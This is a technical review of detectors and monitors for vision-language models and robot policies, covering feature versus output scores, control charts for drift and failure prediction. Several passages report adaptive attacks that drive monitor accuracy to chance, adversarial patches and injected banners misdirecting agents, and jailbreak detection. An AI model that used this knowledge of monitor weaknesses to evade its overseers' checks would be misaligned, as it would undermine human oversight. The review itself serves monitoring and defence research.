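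The theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches. Its proof depends on adding distances together, and the usual measure of a patch's size, the number of neighbouring pixels it changes, is not a true distance.

### Small perturbations in vision-language models

Recent work has moved from classifiers to vision-language models, which relate images to text. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several feature scores on four of these models. It compared them with MCM, an output baseline that applies a softmax to the similarities between an image and the class names. On ImageNet images, with a fixed attack on a CLIP model, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 99.7%, Mahalanobis distance 96.6% and MCM 86.1%.

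The choice of features mattered even against a fixed attacker. ALBEF, another of the models, combines image and text features in a later network. When the attack targeted those combined features, detection by nearest-neighbour distance in the image encoder fell to 51.9% on ImageNet. Mahalanobis distance reached 81.4% and MCM reached 63.0%.

They then tested an adaptive attacker who knew the model, the type of score and the rule for setting the threshold, but not the exact reference images. The table gives AUROC in percent on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) is a feature score based on the spread of distances from an image to its neighbours.

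| Model | Nearest neighbours, fixed | Nearest neighbours, adaptive | LID, fixed | LID, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with ResNet-50 | 100.0 | 67.8 | 98.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 100.0 | 61.2 | 99.4 | 31.6 |
| ALBEF | 99.8 | 51.4 | 95.0 | 71.8 |
| TCL | 96.1 | 51.3 | 90.9 | 77.2 |

*GeoDetect* concludes that its scores remain reliable under adaptive attack, but an AUROC of 51% is no better than guessing, and 31.6% is worse. LID did better on a second set of photographs, where its AUROC stayed at 84% to 93% against the same kind of attack. Even these figures may be too high, because the test probably didn't find the strongest attack available. An adaptive attacker can always use the fixed attack, yet for attacks on ALBEF's combined features, LID's AUROC was higher against the adaptive attacker (89.8%) than against the fixed one (74.3%). The test also had no output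 baseline, because MCM needs class names and this task has none.

The theory in *GeoDetect* has a similar gap because it doesn't cover adaptive attackers. It proves that adversarial features lie unusually far from normal ones, but it assumes the attacker moves them as far as possible, as measured by something close to the Mahalanobis distance. The theory does help explain the excellent results against fixed attacks.

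A second detector for CLIP models performed better under adaptive attack, though still not well enough to rely on. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares each image with 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, food and other subjects. It summarizes the similarities, and how they change when the image is slightly blurred or shifted, in 43 numbers. A small network trained on normal and adversarial images turns those numbers into a score. The method falls between a feature score and an output score, because the similarities resemble logits for categories that the classifier doesn't use.

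The new detector beat the MSP against fixed attacks in 39 of 45 combinations of dataset, model and attack. The MSP did better in the other six, all on Tiny-ImageNet. The comparison favoured the new detector because it had trained on examples of each attack, whereas the MSP needs no training on attacks. Against attackers who took each detector into account, the new detector's average AUROC was 79.3% on CIFAR10, compared with 69.3% for the Mahalanobis distance. On STL-10, another set of photographs, the figures were 83.8% and 73.2%. That test did not include the MSP, so it doesn't show whether feature scores or output scores withstand an adaptive attacker better.

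Output monitors can fail in the same way. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested one that checks whether a robot policy's actions match its written plan. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.996 when an attacker swapped an object's name in the text, but an adaptive text attack reduced this to 0.493. Its AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.69 on small image perturbations of five strengths.

Detecting a perturbation is also different from predicting its effect. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) perturbed 200 photographs to make a vision-language model describe a coconut. They tracked the rank of the word "coconut" among the model's 152,064 possible tokens. Where visual information enters the language model, the word rose by an average of 5,724 places for the 38 images on which the attack worked, and by 3,619 places in a sample of images that resisted it. By the last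 layer, the word was 3,754 places above its normal rank for the successful attacks but 1,580 places below it for the failed ones.

An alarm based on the encoder could therefore reveal tampering but would predict errors poorly, because it could fire on many images that the model describes correctly. The experiment covered one model and one target caption and didn't establish why the later layers differed.

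### Patches in a robot's view

A robot's joint sensors measure where its arm is, which provides a check that an image alone cannot. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, found that adversarial patches that work across many tasks tend to distort the policy's visual representation of the robot's arm. Some patches suppress the arm's features, while others create arm-like features where the patch is.

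Their monitor uses the joint angles, the arm's known shape and the camera's calibration to work out which image patches should show the arm. It then measures where the encoder's features place the arm:

R_k = D_B(z_k) − D_R(z_k)

Here z_k is the feature vector for image patch *k*, D_R is its squared Mahalanobis distance from normal arm features, and D_B is its squared distance from normal background features. A high R_k means that the patch looks like part of the arm. A softmax over all patches turns these values into weights w_k, and the alarm score is

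score = √(Σ_k w_k d_k²)

where d_k is the distance from patch *k* to the nearest place where the arm should be. If all the weight falls on the real arm, the score is 0. If 10% of it falls on a spot ten patches away, the score is √(0.1 × 10²), or about 3.2. A feature vector can thus look perfectly normal and still raise the alarm because it appears in the wrong place.

The assumed attacker had a public version of the policy but not the fine-tuned version on the robot. The patches cut OpenVLA's success rate to 10% or less on every LIBERO task suite, and the monitor detected them better than existing methods. In two further tests with adaptive attackers, the attack became less effective at disrupting the robot. These results are encouraging, but two tests can't establish security against every adaptive attacker. The baselines were defences that use only the images, so the experiment doesn't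 show whether an action-based monitor would do as well. The method also depends on joint sensors that the attacker can't alter.

A simpler approach is to train a linear classifier to recognize a patch's effect on the policy's internal features. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues did this in *Detect and Suppress* (2026), using the fifth layer of the language model inside π0.5, a robot policy. Against a fixed attacker whose patch appeared intermittently, the classifier caught 82% to 85% of the affected frames and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the others. They did not compare it with an output score.

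The same classifier flagged every frame with a patch of random noise, but only 6% of frames with a white patch and 2% with a black one. It had probably learned to recognize a kind of texture as well as, or instead of, the attack's effect on the robot, so a harmless object with a busy pattern might trigger it.

A defence can also use features and outputs together. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for image regions that hold OpenVLA's attention but don't contain the arm. It tries covering or altering each region, then favours edits that draw attention away from it and make the next action less uncertain. Against one fixed attack, this raised the policy's success rate from 0% to 52.9%, compared with 40.8% for PAD, a method that removes patches from the image. Success ranged from 38.3% to 54.6% across four such attacks. Each decision averaged about 0.55 seconds, which is slow for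 a moving arm. These figures measure how well the robot recovered, so they can't show which of the two signals is better at detecting a patch.

### Images that misdirect an agent

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment on software agents that operate websites from screenshots. Changes to fewer than 5% of a web page's pixels misdirected the agents 67% of the time. This attack overlaps with small perturbations because the changes were imperceptible. A readable banner is a different problem, because the agent can perceive it correctly and still be wrong to obey it.

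Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, show that a test of this kind can easily mislead. They placed banners with malicious instructions on screenshots from recorded web sessions and trained a linear classifier on the internal features of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. The classifier separated screenshots with these banners from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

They then replaced the instructions with gibberish of the same length, in the same position, font and colour. The classifier separated these screens from clean ones about as well as before, and it couldn't reliably tell the malicious banners from the gibberish. It may have detected little more than the presence of a banner, in which case an ordinary cookie notice could set it off. Twenty test sessions are too few to rule out some sensitivity to the meaning. They also didn't test an attacker who adapts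 to the classifier, or compare the classifier with a baseline that monitors outputs.

An encoder monitor may be poorly suited to detecting this threat, since the danger depends on what the words ask the agent to do. *HiddenDetect* (2025) studied jailbreaks, inputs meant to make a model ignore its safety training, in a vision-language model. Harmful and harmless requests overlapped in the early layers of its language model and separated most clearly at layers 22 to 24, which run well after the encoder.

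## How does a control chart detect a shift over time?

The detectors compared so far judge one image at a time, so they can miss a gradual change such as a clouding lens. A control chart can reveal such a change by tracking their scores over time. According to *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, Walter Shewhart introduced these charts in 1931 to separate ordinary variation from variation with a specific cause. For a robot, small differences in lighting are ordinary variation, and a scratched lens is a specific cause.

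### Limits and false alarms

An engineer first records scores over a baseline period in which the system works normally, and calculates their mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. After deployment, the monitor converts each new score *x* into standard deviations from the baseline mean:

y = (x − μ₀) / σ₀

The simplest chart, called a three-sigma or Shewhart chart, raises an alarm whenever *y* is above 3 or below −3. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, 0.27% of them fall outside these limits even when nothing has changed. The average number of scores until an alarm, called the average run length, is then 1/0.0027, or about 370. This is tolerable in a factory that measures one part an hour, but a robot that scores 10 frames a second produces 36,000 scores an hour, and about 97 of them would trigger false alarms.

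Run lengths are skewed, so many false alarms come sooner than the average suggests. For this reason, *A nonparametric control chart based on the Mann-Whitney statistic* (2008) favors percentiles over averages. With three-sigma limits, half of all runs end in a false alarm within about 256 frames, and 24% do so within the first 100.

The chart is also slow to detect small shifts. If the mean score rises by one standard deviation, only 2.3% of frames cross a limit, so the alarm takes 44 frames on average. Forty frames in a row at *y* = 2 would be overwhelming evidence of a shift if the frames were independent, but they would not trigger an alarm because this chart tests each frame separately.

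### Adding up small deviations

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart keeps two running totals, one for upward shifts and one for downward shifts:

C⁺ₙ = max(0, C⁺ₙ₋₁ + yₙ − k)

C⁻ₙ = max(0, C⁻ₙ₋₁ − yₙ − k)

Both totals start at 0, and the chart raises an alarm when either exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* pulls the totals back towards zero, so ordinary variation doesn't accumulate. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting *k* to half the size of the shift the engineer wants to detect. He explains that a negative total is reset to zero because it means only that recent data look normal. Without the reset, a long normal period would build up a large negative total that a real shift would first have to cancel.

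*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook, works through 15 simulated readings whose mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations from the eighth reading onwards. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the upper total develops like this:

| Reading | y | Upper total |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
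| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm at reading 12, although no reading crosses the three-sigma limits. An engineer can estimate when the shift began by finding the last reading where the total was zero, but the estimate can be poor. Here the total was last zero at reading 1, so the estimated start is reading 2, which is six readings too early.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart takes a different approach to pooling evidence. It gives recent scores more weight than old ones:

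zₙ = λyₙ + (1 − λ)zₙ₋₁

With λ = 0.2, the newest score has 20% of the weight in the average, the one before it 16%, and so on. The control limits are ±*L*√(λ/(2 − λ)), but slightly narrower for the first few readings. With *L* = 2.938, they are ±0.98. A single score of 4 would move an average of zero to only 0.8, so this chart rarely reacts to one strange frame.

The table gives the same chapter's average run lengths for independent, normally distributed scores. The first row gives the average time to a false alarm, and the other rows give average times to detect a shift.

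| Shift in standard deviations | Three-sigma | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the three-sigma chart, and has fewer false alarms. The three-sigma chart is slightly faster for very large shifts, so engineers often run both.

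At 10 frames a second, however, one false alarm every 465 frames is still 77 an hour. The limits have to be much wider, and wider limits favor the CUSUM. By a standard approximation, raising *h* from 5 to 12.5 reduces false alarms to about one every 24 hours. The CUSUM then takes about 25 frames, or 2.5 seconds, to detect a shift of one standard deviation. A Shewhart chart with the same false-alarm rate would need limits of ±4.86 and would take about 17,800 frames, or half an hour, to detect the same shift.

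### Errors in the baseline

These figures assume that the engineer knows the true mean and standard deviation, but a short baseline gives only estimates. In the textbook's simulation of a standard method that uses 25 small groups of readings, the estimated standard deviation was too low half the time, and more than 10% too low in one case out of ten. If the estimate is 10% too low, limits intended to be at three sigma are actually at 2.7 sigma, and false alarms come every 144 frames on average instead of every 370.

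The remedy is to widen the limits according to the size of the baseline. In the textbook's example with 100 baseline readings, the EWMA's *L* has to rise from 2.938 to 3.384 to give 90% confidence that false alarms are at least 465 readings apart on average. The wider limits delay detection only slightly.

Another mistake is to let the baseline follow the data. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* that machine-learning researchers call the CUSUM the Page–Hinkley test. Quality engineers usually fix the baseline mean in advance, while machine-learning versions mostly use the average of all readings so far. If a lens clouds slowly, that average rises with the scores and hides part of the change. A fixed baseline avoids this but eventually goes out of date for harmless reasons, such as a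 new season, and someone has to decide when to replace it.

### Charting many features together

An engineer could also chart each feature separately, but the false alarms would add up. *Chapter 7 Multivariate Control Charts*, from the same textbook, gives the chance that at least one of *p* independent three-sigma charts raises a false alarm as 1 − (1 − 0.0027)^p. For the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, that chance is 99.6% on every frame.

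Hotelling's T² chart combines the features into one number:

T² = n (z̄ − μ₀)ᵀ S₀⁻¹ (z̄ − μ₀)

Here z̄ is the average of *n* feature vectors, and μ₀ and S₀ are now the mean vector and covariance matrix of the baseline features. For a single frame, *n* is 1 and T² equals the label-free squared Mahalanobis distance, so an engineer who sets a threshold on that distance for each frame is already using a T² chart.

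T² can also detect an unusual combination of values that are each ordinary on their own. In one of the textbook's examples, two measurements normally rise and fall together. T² flags two groups of readings in which they don't, while separate charts for each measurement flag neither group.

The factor *n* makes small, consistent shifts much easier to detect. Suppose an encoder has 100 features and fog moves their mean by a Mahalanobis distance of 1. For a single frame, the average T² rises from 100 to 101, which is undetectable because T² has a standard deviation of about 14 across normal frames. If the monitor averages the features of 100 independent frames before computing T², the average T² rises from 100 to 200. Averaging 100 separate T² values is much less sensitive, because their average rises by only 1 and has a standard deviation of 1.4.

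Averaging the features works less well than averaging the distances when the change affects only a few images, because the normal images dilute it. In this example, averaging the distances works better if fewer than one image in ten is unusual. Above that fraction, averaging the features works better, provided the unusual images all differ from normal in the same direction.

Computing T² requires inverting S₀, so an engineer needs more independent baseline frames than features, and preferably many times more. With 2,048 features and 3,000 baseline frames, the textbook's formula implies that new normal frames have an average T² of about 6,470, compared with 2,048 if S₀ were known exactly. A limit based on the lower figure would flag almost every normal frame. The engineer can avoid this by reducing the number of features first or by setting the limit from held-out data.

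### Correlated frames and skewed scores

Video frames are far from independent. In an extreme case, a robot looks at one view for a second, producing ten identical scores, and then moves to an unrelated view. If a view has an ordinary score of *y* = 1.1, each frame adds 0.6 to the CUSUM's upper total. Ten frames add 6, which exceeds the limit of 5. Any view with *y* above 1 or below −1 triggers an alarm, and 32% of normal views have scores in that range. The chart would raise a false alarm about every three seconds or less, instead of every 46 seconds.

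Correlation can also distort the baseline. The textbook's standard method estimates the standard deviation from the range within small groups of successive readings. In the example, most of these groups contain identical scores, so the estimate would be far too small. Neighbouring frames in real video differ slightly, but the limits would still be much too narrow.

A common remedy is to predict each score from the previous one and chart the prediction errors, which should be independent. However, this makes sustained shifts harder to detect. If each score has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, a lasting shift of one standard deviation in the scores moves the errors by 2.3 of their own standard deviations on the first frame and only 0.23 after that, because the prediction adapts to the new level. The EWMA may be a better choice. *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* found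 that its ability to detect shifts in the mean is quite robust to correlation. Its usual limits may still not keep false alarms rare, so an engineer should set them from recordings of normal operation. Charting one average per trip or per day may be simplest.

The false alarm rate also depends on the shape of the scores' distribution. If the scores follow an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, the chance of exceeding the mean by three standard deviations is e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. The average time to a false alarm then falls from 370 readings to 54.6, and SigmaXL's *Shewhart ARL* gives the same result. At 10 frames a second, that is about 660 false alarms an hour. The squared Mahalanobis distance follows exactly an exponential distribution when there are two Gaussian features. With many independent Gaussian features, its distribution is close to normal, but real features often have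 more extreme values than a Gaussian predicts.

Pooling several scores helps because averages are usually closer to normal than single scores. Borror, Montgomery and Runger showed that an EWMA chart can be designed to keep its false-alarm rate close to the intended one even when the readings are skewed or heavy-tailed. A chart that uses only the ranks of the scores, such as the Mann–Whitney chart, is another option and doesn't require a normal distribution.

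### Medical scans and a welding line

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, Ghada Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other institutions tested control charts on two main medical imaging tasks. In the first, the normal images are CT scans showing horizontal slices of the body, and the monitor must detect slices in other directions. In the second, the normal images are chest X-rays, and the monitor must detect other kinds of scan.

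For each image, the monitor measures either the Mahalanobis distance from the average training features or the cosine similarity to them, which depends on the angle between the two vectors. It flags the image if the result is more than three standard deviations from the training mean. For the X-rays, the features came from the last convolutional layer of a network trained to tell healthy chests from abnormal ones. For CT, they came from the logits layer of a network trained to tell the normal slices from the wrong ones. The CT test therefore used what this report calls an output score, and its network had already been trained on examples of the unfamiliar class.

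The best CT method had an accuracy of 0.913. It caught 98.0% of the wrong slices but also flagged 15.2% of the correct ones, about 56 times the 0.27% false-alarm rate that normal theory predicts for three-sigma limits. The reported accuracy of 0.995 for chest X-rays can't be quite right. That detector caught 98.4% of unfamiliar images and accepted 99.1% of chest X-rays, and accuracy is a weighted average of those two rates, so it can't exceed 0.991.

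The choice of features mattered much more than the choice of distance. On CT scans, features from an autoencoder, a network trained only to compress and reconstruct images, caught at most 1.4% of the wrong slices. On chest X-rays, the same type of network reached an accuracy of up to 0.933.

To test drift detection, Zamzmi and colleagues simulated a hospital that processes 100 images a day for 60 days, and charted the daily average score. For CT, 0–1% of images were wrong in the first month and 3–5% in the second. A CUSUM chart detected the change within two days. The three-sigma chart raised one alarm, on day 37, and then returned to normal. For X-rays, the share of wrong images rose to 2–4%. The CUSUM chart detected this change in one or two days, depending on its allowance, but the three-sigma chart did not detect it.

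The comparison may understate how well the three-sigma chart can perform. The study describes limits based on the variation between individual images, but an average of 100 independent images varies only a tenth as much, so those limits would be ten times too wide for daily averages. The CUSUM had no false alarms in the first month of either simulation, but 30 days without one are still compatible with an average of one every ten or eleven days.

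The CUSUM had more trouble with a subtler change, the appearance of children's X-rays among adults'. It detected the change quickly but had already raised several false alarms. The researchers attribute this partly to older teenagers, whose X-rays resemble those of adults. The abstract of the journal version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, reports that the monitor individually flagged 85.4% of the children's images and detected the drift within a day.

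These experiments don't compare a feature chart with an output chart on the same task. *VMLC* (Mascha, 2023) comes closer, using a camera that checks laser welds on a production line. A ResNet classifies each weld as good or defective, and its early layers also serve as the encoder of an autoencoder that reconstructs the image. The monitor charts the average reconstruction error over batches of 50 images, with an upper limit three standard deviations above the normal mean.

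Mascha simulated a camera that gradually shifted and rotated, and each alarm prompted a repair that put the camera back in place. The output chart used one minus the classifier's top probability (MSP). The table gives the number of repairs and the classification accuracy, which for the welds is averaged over the two classes. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Repair policy | Welds, accuracy | Welds, repairs | MNIST, accuracy | MNIST, repairs |
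|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 63.5% | 0 | 76.2% | 0 |
| Reconstruction-error chart | 96.2% | 4 | 98.2% | 4 |
| Output chart | 96.2% | 14 | 99.3% | 18 |
| Repair after every batch | 96.5% | 147 | 99.3% | 138 |

On the welds, the reconstruction-error chart matched the output chart's accuracy with fewer than a third of the repairs. Mascha argues that frequent unnecessary alarms would make operators lose trust in the system. On MNIST, however, the output chart's extra repairs reduced the error rate from 1.8% to 0.7%. A fairer comparison would adjust the limits so that both charts triggered the same number of repairs.

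The reconstruction error also detected weld images from a second, differently positioned camera better than the classifier output did, with detection scores of 0.973 and 0.808 respectively. But a separate autoencoder that didn't share the classifier's layers worked just as well. Sharing them mainly saved memory and training time. The experiment supports monitoring something other than the output, but it doesn't show that the classifier's own features are essential.

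An output chart can be more directly useful if the correct answers eventually arrive. Franck and colleagues designed a CUSUM that compares a classifier's probabilities with the correct labels. It can detect when those probabilities stop matching how often the classifier is right, without access to its internal features. A robot rarely receives the correct label for each frame, but it may learn whether each task succeeded, and a similar chart could then compare predicted with actual success.

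### Repeated tests on a growing stream

Another way to detect a shift is to test repeatedly whether recent and older scores come from the same distribution, but each additional test is another chance of a false alarm. In *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020) simulated streams of 100 normal readings and tested the growing sample after every reading from the 20th onwards. Each test alone had a 5% false-alarm rate, but 23% of the streams had at least one false alarm.

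To avoid this, they used a change-point model. After each new reading, the model compares the readings before and after every possible split in the history and finds the split with the largest difference. It raises an alarm if that difference exceeds a limit, which grows over time so that the chance of a false alarm stays the same at each step, provided none has occurred already. That split also gives an estimate of when the shift began.

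They tried this on features from a classifier's second-to-last layer. For each batch of 16 images, they averaged the features and measured the distance from that average to the training average. After 59 normal batches, the images changed to another kind, for example from animals to plants, either suddenly or over about 20 batches. The alternative method compared the latest 20 distances with the previous 20, without correcting for repeated tests.

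Both methods detected all 60 changes, but the uncorrected tests produced 118 false alarms and the change-point model produced none. The change-point model was slower, taking about 7 batches instead of 5.7 to detect sudden changes and 18 to 20 instead of 13 to 14 to detect gradual ones. The experiment shows the value of correcting for repeated tests, but replacing every animal with a plant is an easy shift to detect, and there was no output score for comparison.

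A monitor with the same chance of a false alarm at every step will eventually raise one. A conformal martingale can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Vladimir Vovk, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alexander Gammerman introduced the idea in *Testing Exchangeability On-Line* (2003). The monitor compares each new score with all earlier ones and computes a p-value, which is small if the score is unusually high. If every ordering of the scores is equally likely, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, provided ties are broken at random.

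The monitor then treats each p-value as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. It starts with a capital of M₀ = 1 and updates it by a rule such as:

Mₙ = Mₙ₋₁ × 0.5/√pₙ

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, a value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a value of 1 halves it. When nothing has changed, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. Three p-values of 0.01 at the start would raise the capital to 125 and trigger an alarm. The robot test by Luo and colleagues gives the same kind of limit on false alarms over its whole run.

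This guarantee can make the monitor slow to react later. In a normal period, the typical multiplier is below 1, and the capital typically falls to a few billionths after 100 readings. If a shift then occurs, the capital has to recover all of that loss before it can trigger an alarm. Resetting the capital to 1 whenever it falls lower solves this problem, and the logarithm of the capital then behaves like a CUSUM, with its reset at zero. The reset weakens the guarantee because false alarms will eventually occur, but with an alarm limit of 100 they are at least 100 readings apart on average. To guarantee an average of at most one false alarm a day at 10 frames a second, the limit would have to be 864,000.

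The method doesn't require normally distributed scores, but correlated video frames violate its assumption about order, so it is better suited to one score per trip. The shifted scores also enter the history used for comparison, so if the method doesn't raise an alarm fairly soon after a shift, it may never raise one.

### Evidence for monitoring outputs in batches

The classifier's output is a strong choice to monitor when an engineer can collect a whole batch of images before deciding whether the data has shifted. In *Failing Loudly* (2019), Stephan Rabanser, Stephan Günnemann and Zachary Lipton compared ways to detect a shift between a batch of new images and a set of familiar ones. They tested the methods on MNIST and CIFAR10, simulating changes such as added noise, rotated images, adversarial images and a different mix of classes. One of the best methods used the softmax probabilities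 of an ordinary classifier.

The method applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the probabilities for each class, measuring the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. It divides the permitted false-alarm rate equally among the tests, so with ten classes and a 5% overall rate, each test uses a 0.5% threshold.

This result is consistent with the weaknesses of output scores on single images. A classifier may be confidently wrong about one foggy picture, but fog can still change how often it predicts each class and the distribution of its confidence across hundreds of pictures. Monitoring ten probabilities also requires far fewer tests than monitoring 2,048 features. A change that doesn't affect the logits can't be detected from the outputs, however large the batch.

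Rabanser and colleagues compared the classifier's outputs with raw pixels, random projections, principal components and autoencoder features, but not with features from the classifier's last layer or a large pretrained encoder. The study is good evidence that outputs shouldn't be dismissed, but much weaker evidence that they detect shift better than the features a robot engineer would monitor today.

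### Charts for a moving camera

The welding camera records the same kind of scene all day, and the medical simulations drew their images at random, but a moving agent changes its own input. The encoder's features may shift when a car enters a tunnel or a robot arm's gripper approaches an object, even though nothing is wrong. A chart with one fixed mean would either raise an alarm each time or need limits so wide that it would miss real faults.

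Hospitals have a similar problem when they monitor surgical deaths, because some patients are much sicker than others. Franck and colleagues describe a risk-adjusted CUSUM that accounts for each patient's condition, with limits that change as the risks do. An engineer could compare a car's scores with those from earlier trips through the same tunnel, or an arm's scores with those from the same stage of the task. The chart would then track the difference between each score and the expected score for that situation. Estimating the expected score requires enough normal runs in each situation, so this method can't help in a place the robot has never visited.

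The chart's averaging period should depend on the fault. A daily average is enough to detect a clouding lens, but detecting a camera knocked out of position during a task requires a shorter period or a per-frame threshold.

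## Do a robot policy's features predict its failures better than its actions do?

A robot policy's features usually predict its failures better than its actions do if the detector can learn from recorded failures. Without such recordings, neither is consistently better. On tasks that are new to the detector, novelty scores computed from image features do worse than a good action score. Many of the best feature detectors use layers far downstream of the vision encoder, where the policy has combined the image with the instruction and a planned movement.

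### Where a monitor can read a policy

VLAs differ in how they produce an action once the language model has combined the image features with the instruction. OpenVLA produces an action as a series of tokens, as a language model produces words, so each token has a probability. Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5 use flow matching, in which a part called the action expert refines random noise over several steps into an action chunk that comes without a probability.

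A monitor can read such a policy in four places:

- The observation embedding consists of the vision encoder's features, often joined with the robot's own joint or hand positions. It describes the scene but not the planned movement.
- The layers of the language model combine the scene with the instruction. Mahato and Ren took their early-warning signals for OpenVLA from here.
- The last hidden layer before the action combines the scene, the instruction and the planned movement. The numbers in it are called late features below.
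- The actions themselves require no access to the network.

A policy's late features are very close to its actions, since often only a single linear layer maps the features to the actions. A detector's success on late features is therefore only weak evidence that monitoring the vision encoder would work.

### What the actions can reveal

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2025) divides failures into erratic behaviour and a lack of progress on the task. Its score for erratic behaviour, STAC, measures how consistent the robot's plans are. The policy plans a chunk of movements at a time and usually replans before it has carried out the whole chunk, so successive chunks overlap. STAC is computed by sampling many chunks at each planning step and measuring how much the distribution of planned movements changes between steps over the overlapping period.

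*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) also samples many chunks, but compares chunks planned at the same moment. Its action-chunk entropy (ACE) sorts the sampled movements into bins and measures how widely they spread. The paper uses entropy instead of variance because variance is high when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, even if both plans are good. Entropy stays fairly low if the samples form two tight groups.

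Sampling is slow with a large VLA, so Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, compare only the chunks that the policy produces anyway. For each direction of hand movement, their action chunk consistency (ACC) is:

ACC = average of |previous plan − new plan| / range of the new plan

Suppose the previous plan puts the hand at 10, 12 and 15 cm over the next three steps, and the new plan puts it at 10, 11 and 12 cm. The average difference is 1.33 cm, which is divided by the 2 cm the new plan covers to give a score of 0.67. The same differences during a 20 cm movement would give only 0.07. The score is scaled this way because a small mismatch matters less in a fast motion than in a precise one. The monitor averages the scores for the three directions, then applies an EWMA that gives the newest value 10% of the weight, since a single change of plan is often harmless.

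### Learning only from successful runs

Recording failures can be expensive or dangerous, so many detectors are trained only on successful runs. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine such detection scores on single-task policies. The best score in its FAIL-Detect framework, logpZO, is computed from the observation embedding. A normalizing flow fitted to embeddings from successful runs maps each new embedding to a noise vector Z, and the score is ‖Z‖². This avoids calculating how much the flow stretches space, a term in the usual density formula that is hard to estimate when the embedding has many dimensions.

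Xu and colleagues report that their method detected failures faster and more accurately than earlier detectors, including STAC. This result favours observation embeddings, but only two of the nine scores, STAC and a measure of how smooth the movements were, used actions alone.

Römer and colleagues tested a wider mix on five tasks, two of them with real robots. Their own feature score, RND-OE, also uses the observation embedding, which comes from a ResNet-18 image encoder. One small network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on successful runs. The score is the difference between the two networks' outputs, which is larger on unfamiliar embeddings. Their full detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only when RND-OE and ACE are both high.

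The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of failures flagged and the percentage of successes not flagged. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | RND-OE | logpZO | STAC | ACE | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 59 | 67 | 48 | 65 | 66 |
| Stacking blocks | 70 | 69 | 66 | 73 | 73 |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | 55 | 55 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Folding a rope (real) | 72 | 65 | 67 | 82 | 85 |
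| Pushing a chair (real) | 80 | 92 | 88 | 80 | 96 |
| Average | 67 | 69 | 68 | 74 | 78 |

ACE matched or beat RND-OE on every task, although logpZO beat ACE at sorting and at pushing the chair. A weakness of novelty scores is that they can respond to changes that don't make the policy fail. For the task with the T-shaped object, Römer and colleagues used data from Agia and colleagues in which the object's shape and size vary. The change is visible from the first frame, and RND-OE raised its alarms after only 2% of the run on average, but many of those runs succeeded.

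Requiring both scores helps because a policy can still succeed when only the scene looks unusual or only its actions are briefly uncertain. With the threshold that gave the best results, FIPER caught 91% of failures and wrongly flagged 35% of successful runs. Raising an alarm on either score caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic for all the methods, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's averaging window and threshold type by its results on the same five tasks.

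Seligmann and colleagues compared features and actions as predictors of failure on two VLAs, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA. Their feature score, LLMD, is a label-free Mahalanobis distance computed from late features. In a flow-matching policy, those features depend on the random starting noise as well as the scene, so the monitor computes each score from a single run of the action expert, always starting from the same noise. It keeps a separate mean and covariance for each position in the action chunk and uses the largest distance across positions as the score.

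They report the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of failures caught, and the area combines the two over all alarm thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1 and a random one scores about the share of runs that fail, so figures from different tasks aren't directly comparable. "Either" means an alarm on one of the two scores is enough.

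| Real-robot task | X-VLA: LLMD / ACC / either | π0.5: LLMD / ACC / either |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.83 / 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.73 / 0.95 / 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.90 / 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.69 / 0.62 / 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.78 / 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.58 / 0.60 / 0.63 |
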